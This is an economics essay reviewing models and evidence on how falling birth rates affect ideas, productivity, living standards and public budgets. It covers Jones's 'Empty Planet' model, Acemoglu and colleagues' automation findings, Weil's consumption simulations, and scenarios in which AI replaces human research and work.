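Suppose the stock of ideas initially grows by 1 per cent a year and the population falls by 1 per cent a year, close to the rate that a TFR of 1.5 produces. With b = 3, the stock of ideas levels off at 4^(1/3), or 1.59, times today's level. Income per person also rises by 59 per cent before levelling off, with about half of the gain in the first fifty years. With another plausible set of values, income ends about 90 per cent higher. Jones calls this outcome, in which income stagnates while the population shrinks, the Empty Planet.

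Parents in the model don't count their children's future ideas when deciding how many to have, so births are lower than would be best for everyone. Subsidies could correct this, but not indefinitely, because one more person adds less to the growth of ideas as the population shrinks and knowledge per person grows. In Jones's calculation, once productivity growth has slowed to about 0.1 per cent a year, even the best possible policy leads to a shrinking population.

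He adds that the model is not a forecast, and mentions in one sentence that AI might keep ideas growing without people. His equation can include this possibility if N is replaced by N + M, where M is the number of AI systems that each do as much research as a person.

- If M stays constant, A^b keeps rising by at least a fixed amount each year. Ideas have no ceiling, even with hardly any people left.
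- If M grows by 6 per cent a year, the growth of ideas settles at 6/b, or 2 per cent a year.
- If better technology makes AI research cheaper, M depends on A. When a 1 per cent improvement in technology allows more than b per cent more AI researchers, growth speeds up over time.

These results assume that AI can replace people in every part of research. If some steps still need a person, the number of people still matters. Suppose research effort is the square root of N × M, the number of people (N) falls by 1 per cent a year and M grows by 3 per cent. Effort then grows by only 1 per cent a year and ideas by a third of 1 per cent. If M grew more slowly than N fell, ideas would level off again.

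In Jones's model, AI that did all research would also remove the main reason for encouraging births, because an extra person would no longer noticeably raise anyone else's income.

### Do low birth rates raise income per worker?

Acemoglu and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from historical data. They compared 107 countries' birth rates in 1950 with the growth of output per working-age adult from 1970 to 2020, controlling for each country's income and its numbers of younger and older workers in 1970. One fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 was associated with about 26 per cent higher output per working-age adult in 2020. Total output was about the same despite the smaller workforce.

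Thirty years after a smaller generation reached working age, a country had about 15 per cent fewer people of working age than it otherwise would have. That alone would have cut output by roughly 9 per cent, but productivity was about 16 per cent higher, enough to make up the loss. The proposed explanation is that firms automate when young workers are scarce. Countries with lower birth rates also exported a larger share of high-technology goods and had a larger share of patents in computing. The evidence on automation patents is weaker, and neither women's employment nor schooling seems to explain the result.

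Deaths in the Second World War offered another test of the theory that scarce young workers lead to automation, because soldiers' deaths removed young men while civilian deaths were spread across all ages. Among 31 countries, military deaths equal to 1 per cent of the pre-war population were associated with about 9.5 per cent higher income per person in 1985. Civilian deaths on the same scale were associated with about 3.5 per cent lower income, although that estimate could be due to chance. These results fit the theory, but the sample is small, and countries such as Germany and Japan, which lost many soldiers, had other reasons to grow quickly after the war.

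NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026), a summary of the paper, calls the main result robust to allowing for education, urbanisation and regional trends. The result holds when the economists add these one at a time. When they add all three at once, the estimate for countries falls from 0.23 to 0.04 in logarithms, and its margin of error includes both zero and the original figure. The evidence from 722 American commuting zones holds up better. There, one fewer birth per 100 people in 1940 was associated with about 16 per cent higher wages by 2020, or about 7 per cent after all the adjustments.

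The size of the country estimate is also hard to believe. Taken literally, it implies that birth rates in 1950 explain about three-quarters of the difference in growth between the United States and Mexico over fifty years.

Acemoglu and colleagues see their findings as evidence against theories in which larger populations drive growth. Comparing countries can't properly test Jones's version, because ideas cross borders. A country with few young workers can buy machines designed elsewhere, and a worldwide shortage of inventors would slow every country at once, so it wouldn't show up as a difference between countries. Both accounts could be right if fewer workers speed up automation for some decades and fewer inventors slow progress later.

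The economists also caution that future ageing will be much faster than anything in their data, particularly in China, and that they have only indirect evidence that technology caused the gains. If they are right about the past, ageing countries have the strongest reason to adopt AI. Low birth rates would then speed up AI adoption, and AI's effects on jobs, housework and courtship would in turn affect birth rates.

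### Living standards and public budgets

Output per worker leaves out retired people, whose share grows as births fall. Weil (2026), in *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?*, measures consumption across the whole population, adjusted for age. His simulations account for support for children and the elderly, government debt, investment, natural resources and the pace of technological progress. In them, continued low fertility lowers living standards, but the effect is small and slow to appear.

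The effect can be small because a shrinking population has fewer children to support as well as more retired people. If everyone works from 20 to 65 and dies at 85, every 100 workers in a constant population support about 44 children and 44 retired people. In a population that shrinks by 1.1 per cent a year, they support about 31 children and 63 retired people. The number of dependants rises only from 89 to 94, and if everyone consumes the same amount, consumption per person is about 3 per cent lower. The loss is larger if old people need more than children do.

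Weil also finds that a return to replacement fertility would lower American living standards for several decades. If the TFR rose from 1.5 to 2.1, births would rise by 40 per cent at once, but the extra children would not start work for about twenty years. AI that raised births would also lower living standards at first, unless it made up for the missing labour.

Governments are affected more than households because they pay for much of old age. Dettling and Pardue (2026) find that low fertility and ageing have contributed a large part of the growing US federal debt. Much of the spending now goes to pensions and healthcare for baby boomers, and longer lives add to it. Children born in a new baby boom would pay taxes for forty years or more and then retire as well.

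In *The Global Transition*, which divides the world into 17 regions, world output in 2100 is 10 per cent lower with the UN's 2024 population projections than with its 2017 ones, and a third lower with the low variant. Population is about a tenth lower in the first case and almost two-fifths lower in the second, so a smaller population mostly reduces total output and hardly changes output per person.

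A country's share of world output matters more to governments competing for power than to the average family. When the model uses the newer population projections, China's share in 2100 falls from 25.6 to 14.9 per cent, while the American share rises from 11.2 to 14.4. Ending all immigration would cut the American share to 9.2 per cent. In a scenario where capital's share of income grows until 2050 at ten times its recent rate, the American share reaches 25.3 per cent and China's 16.9.

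### If AI ends the need for workers

If machines could do all paid work, including research, a smaller population would no longer mean less output, and the worry about a shrinking workforce would disappear. The effect on population itself is less obvious.

The population could keep declining. A world without jobs would not give couples a new reason to have children, since supplying the economy with workers is not why they have them now. Governments would have one less reason to want births, because they would no longer need young taxpayers to support the old. If the world settled at a total fertility rate of 1.5, a population of ten billion would fall to about 350 million after ten generations, or 300 years. Spears and Geruso worry that a population that small could die out in a disaster that a larger one would survive. Machines that kept farms and hospitals running might reduce that danger,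 but people would then depend completely on the machines.

Recovery would require a lasting rise of half a child or more per woman in many countries. Payments and nursery places have usually produced much smaller gains, though that evidence comes from people who still had jobs. Groups that keep having large families could also bring about a slow recovery, after a long fall in the total population.

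The formula for family size implies faster population growth. If a couple had the same income of 100 from dividends or transfers and no wages to lose, each child would cost them only 5 in goods, and they would have 0.3 × 100/5, or six children. The formula exaggerates such responses, and a life of leisure might offer many attractions besides children.

Such growth could not last. A population that grows by 1 per cent a year is about 21,000 times larger after a thousand years. As Malthus expected, limited resources would eventually stop the growth, though probably by raising prices long before they caused hunger. Land for homes would become expensive even if machines made everything else cheap. In the formula, the six-child couple would return to two children once the cost of each child had tripled to 15. Richer families would reach that point later, so family sizes could differ widely while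 the population was rising.

AI could also affect population size by delaying death. Jones mentions that population could grow despite low fertility if mortality fell to zero. At a total fertility rate of 1.5, with no deaths, each generation would be only about 0.73 times as large as the last. If the first generation had 100 people, later ones would have 73, 54 and so on, and the population would rise for a long time before leveling off at about 370. It could keep growing only if people who lived for centuries also went on having children.
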